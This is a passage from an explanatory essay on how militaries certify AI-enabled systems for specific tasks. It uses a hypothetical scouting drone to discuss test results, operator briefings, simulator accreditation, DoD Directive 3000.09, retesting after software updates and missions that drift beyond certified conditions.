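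Approval in this example also depends on judgement. Suppose 28 of the 193 daytime reports placed the vehicle more than 100 metres from its real position. Somebody would have to decide whether the drone "found" the vehicle in those cases. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 82.5%, and the drone would lose its only certificate. Testers can't avoid this judgement, but they can write the rule down before the first flight, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

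An operator needs more than the word "certified". A useful briefing card would contain something like this:

- Use the drone to search open roads in dry daylight. It found 193 of 200 vehicles in tests and made one false report in about 20 flights.
- Do not rely on it to search a town at night. It found 24 of 40 vehicles, and most of those it missed were parked close to walls.
- Nobody knows how well it works in rain, because there were only 20 tests. There were none on open roads at night or in snow.
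- If the light fades or the road enters a town, treat the rest of the route as unsearched.
- These results apply to software version 3.2.

The card matters most when the drone reports finding nothing. If there is a 20% chance that an enemy vehicle is on the route, an all-clear reduces that chance to about 1% after a dry daytime road search, but only to about 9% after a night search in the town. The two all-clears look the same on the operator's screen, and a convoy commander might act on either.

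### Simulations need approval for a purpose too

The army could try to fill the gaps with thousands of simulated flights. Under a Pentagon instruction that the guidebook summarises, anyone who uses a simulation to support a decision must first have it accredited for a specific intended use. Trust in a simulator is therefore also task-specific. A simulator might predict battery life accurately but draw street lamps and shadows too badly for its night images to be any use in testing a recogniser.

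Real flights can expose a simulator's errors. If the simulator predicts that the drone will find 96% of vehicles on daytime roads, the real result of 193 out of 200 supports using the simulator for that task. If it also predicts 88% for the town at night, where the real drone found 60%, the army shouldn't use it to certify night searches, however many simulated flights it runs. There are no real flights over open roads at night to compare with the simulator's predictions, so it can suggest which tests to run there first but can't replace them.

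### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's binding policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the scouting drone unless the drone were armed.

For armed systems, the directive requires testing in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, so the tests should include cases such as an enemy who learns to hide trucks under trees. The military services must certify that they have trained their operators and must periodically review the training so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do. The requirement is sound, but a service could meet it formally without ensuring that operators understand the system, as the Army did when it certified Patriot crews for completing fixed drills.

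The controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand. The display should show what the system is doing, which actions it will take, and which it leaves to the operator. Such a display could help prevent mistakes like the accidental firing order at Karbala.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Exceptions include weapons that a person supervises while they defend a base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. The Patriot system, which killed three friendly aircrew, would probably be exempt in its automatic mode, although the rules on testing and training would still apply. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports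 that the Pentagon declined to discuss the reviews of any particular weapon, so outsiders can do little to check how they work.

The directive sets no minimum success rate. OUSD(R&E) defends this by arguing that fixed numbers quickly become outdated as technology improves and that developers aim for whatever number a policy sets. This is a fair argument against using one number for every weapon, but it is weaker against a number for a single task, such as the 85% for road searches, because testers can revise that number when the task or the threat changes.

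### Changes in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The defence secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and must then review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

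CSIS argues that the update should define a weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. The directive's rules on testing and training could then apply to a targeting system such as Maven.

The Pentagon revised a separate document, its doctrine on choosing targets, in April 2026. The new version anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If operators become monitors, they will have less time to notice that a system is attempting a task it can't do, and they will depend more on what testers approved beforehand.

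Britain's main policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, is broader. Published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, it covers AI throughout British defence from design to retirement, including systems that carry no weapons. The scouting drone would therefore come under JSP 936 in Britain but fall outside Directive 3000.09 in the United States. The difference matters because a false all-clear from an unarmed drone can lead a convoy into an ambush.

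### Whose evidence should count

A certificate mainly serves the person who authorises a system, whose needs differ from the operator's. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) of the Institute for Defense Analyses argues that the word "trust" hides this difference. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authority has enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. The confidence required depends on the risks and benefits. Commanders need assurance, while operators need to rely on the system appropriately, which also takes training, familiarity and a good interface.

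Tate's definition of trustworthiness is also wider than the guidebook's. It requires that a system dependably do its job and avoid harm, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. The scouting drone would fail this last condition if its operators kept sending it over towns at night, even though its daytime results were excellent. Tate cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in experiments but did not improve detection in clinics. A test of the machine alone, or of people who know they are in a test, can miss such a problem.

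Tate recommends persuading an authority with an assurance case, which is a written argument that links each claim to evidence. For the drone, one claim would be that it finds enough vehicles on daytime roads, and the 200 flights would support it. Another would be that operators won't use the drone outside those conditions. Writing out the case would show that the flights provide no evidence for this second claim, so the army would need to watch operators choosing missions.

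In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and defence official, argues that operators should have the decisive say. Plummer says engineers would define trustworthy AI by its technical security and verification, while lawyers and officials would define it by explainability and human control. Plummer thinks the first definition would produce secure but brittle systems, and the second would make it easier to assign blame than to win. Operators care whether equipment works on a battlefield, and Plummer recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. Plummer proposes a formal assessment of operators' trust that an AI system would have to pass before production or deployment.

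Operators notice things that laboratories miss, and soldiers in the Army's trials were right to judge batteries and radio links along with the AI. But Plummer would measure trustworthiness partly by how widely operators adopt a system, and adoption shows reliance, which can be misplaced. Patriot crews, for example, relied heavily on software that could mistake an aircraft for a missile. Plummer suggests asking whether a system copes with poor communications, reduces mental workload, fits in with other equipment and fails gracefully, but not whether operators know where it fails. The assessment would be more useful if operators first predicted how the system would perform on particular tasks and testers then compared those predictions with the results.

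In *"Trust but Verify"* (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks ask whether operators can trust an autonomous weapon at all. They distinguish two kinds of trust. The first rests on predictability, and people can have it in a tool. The second resembles trust in a comrade and rests on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. They argue that a truly autonomous weapon won't be predictable enough in war for the first kind, and that the way armed forces buy such weapons and train with them prevents the second.

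Task-based certification partly solves the problem of trust by narrowing the job until predictable behavior is enough to justify relying on the system, as it may be for searching a dry road by day. It works less well for broader tasks, and it could not cover an order to find and attack whatever threatens a battalion. Treating the machine as a comrade is also risky, because soldiers predict what a comrade will find hard from what they would find hard themselves. The same assumption misled people about language models.

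These positions conflict more over who makes the final decision than over evidence. Testers can measure how often the drone finds trucks, operators can show whether they understand its limits, and lawyers can judge whether a use is lawful. None of them can supply the others' evidence, so a strong result in one area shouldn't make up for a gap in another. The decision stays inside the armed forces. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, discuss a memorandum that makes the chain of command accountable for AI, with no role for outside regulators. Soldiers who want test results from people with no stake in the weapon will have to rely on the test teams being independent enough.

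### After a software update

A certificate describes the version that was tested. Under Directive 3000.09, changes made after the first operational tests need further testing to check that they haven't damaged critical safety features. A weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, which encourages updates that need retesting.

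Checks of safety features don't measure how well a system does its task. After an update, a drone could still obey its stop command and stay inside its permitted area but be worse at finding trucks.

The quickest check is to replay the recorded images from the original tests, but a similar overall score can make the certificate look safe even when the retrained system has a new weakness. Suppose developers retrain the scouting drone for night searches, and the new version finds 192 of the 200 daytime vehicles, compared with 193 before. All eight vehicles it misses are trucks towing trailers. The old version missed only one of the ten such trucks, so the success rate on them has fallen from 90% to 20%. Testers would see this only by comparing the versions case by case, and operators used to the old version would have no reason to expect it.

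Replaying recorded images also tests only the recogniser. If the update makes the drone fly higher or point its camera differently, the old recordings will no longer match what the camera captures, and the testers will need new flights.

Recent Pentagon policy on weapons that shoot down drones is meant to limit such retesting. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November. Reusing another service's results for the same use saves time and fits task-based certification well. With a learned system, however, testing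 may be the only way to find out whether a change was material, because a retrained recogniser can have the same name, the same controls and almost the same average score as the old one.

A workable rule would tie each certificate to a software version and mark an updated system "unknown" until it passes the old tests again. Software rules that took effect in September 2026 would help with the records. They require teams to document the AI models, versions and important datasets they use to create or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

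The rule can work against a unit when the enemy has changed too. If new camouflage defeats version 3.2, that version's certificate no longer reflects the conditions of the mission, and an untested version 3.3 might be the better choice. In his memo, Hegseth allows interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay. For the scouting drone, an interim approval could let a unit act on version 3.3's reports of vehicles but not on its reports that an area is clear.

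Someone also has to notice when a certificate is out of date. The directive requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or environment that call for more tests, but this may not always happen in practice. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

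### When the mission leaves the certified task

A mission can also move beyond what the system was certified to do, even when the software stays the same. For example, the scouting drone sets off along a dry road in the afternoon, but the column it is following turns off into a town as it gets dark, and the drone is then doing the job it failed in tests. If the last fifth of the route is in the town, the drone's expected success rate over the whole route is still about 89%, so the average would not reveal the problem.

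The directive requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in keeping with their testing, certification and operator training. It also requires a weapon to stop or request the operator's input if it can't finish an attack within the intended time, area and other limits. An unarmed drone could follow a similar rule by comparing its position with a map of built-up areas, measuring the light, and marking everything beyond the limit as unsearched. This works only for conditions that the drone records.

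Handing a decision to the operator works only if the operator responds. OUSD(R&E) wants testers to try these handovers, including cases where the system relies on a person to step in and nobody does. For the scouting drone, that means testing what happens when its request arrives while the operator is busy under fire. If the drone turns back when nobody answers, that might be safe over a road but dangerous over an enemy position.

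Drift can also build up over many missions. A unit flies the drone ten minutes after sunset, and the drone finds a truck. The next week the unit tries half an hour after sunset, and soon it is flying the drone at night. Each success seems to justify the next step, but the unit may never hear about the vehicles that the drone missed. NSPM-11 distinguishes reliability, which means performing as required under given conditions, from robustness, which includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. The unit has started to treat the certificate, which is evidence of the drone's reliability on dry daytime roads, as evidence of robustness.

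A commander may still have good reason to use a drone outside the limits of its certificate. If the only other way to search the town tonight is to send a foot patrol, a drone that finds 60% of vehicles could save lives, provided nobody assumes the town is clear because the drone found nothing. Whoever accepts the risk should have the authority to do so and know the test results. The unit should record the flight, because the results could help testers decide whether to extend the certificate, although the testers would need to allow for missed vehicles that the unit never learned about.
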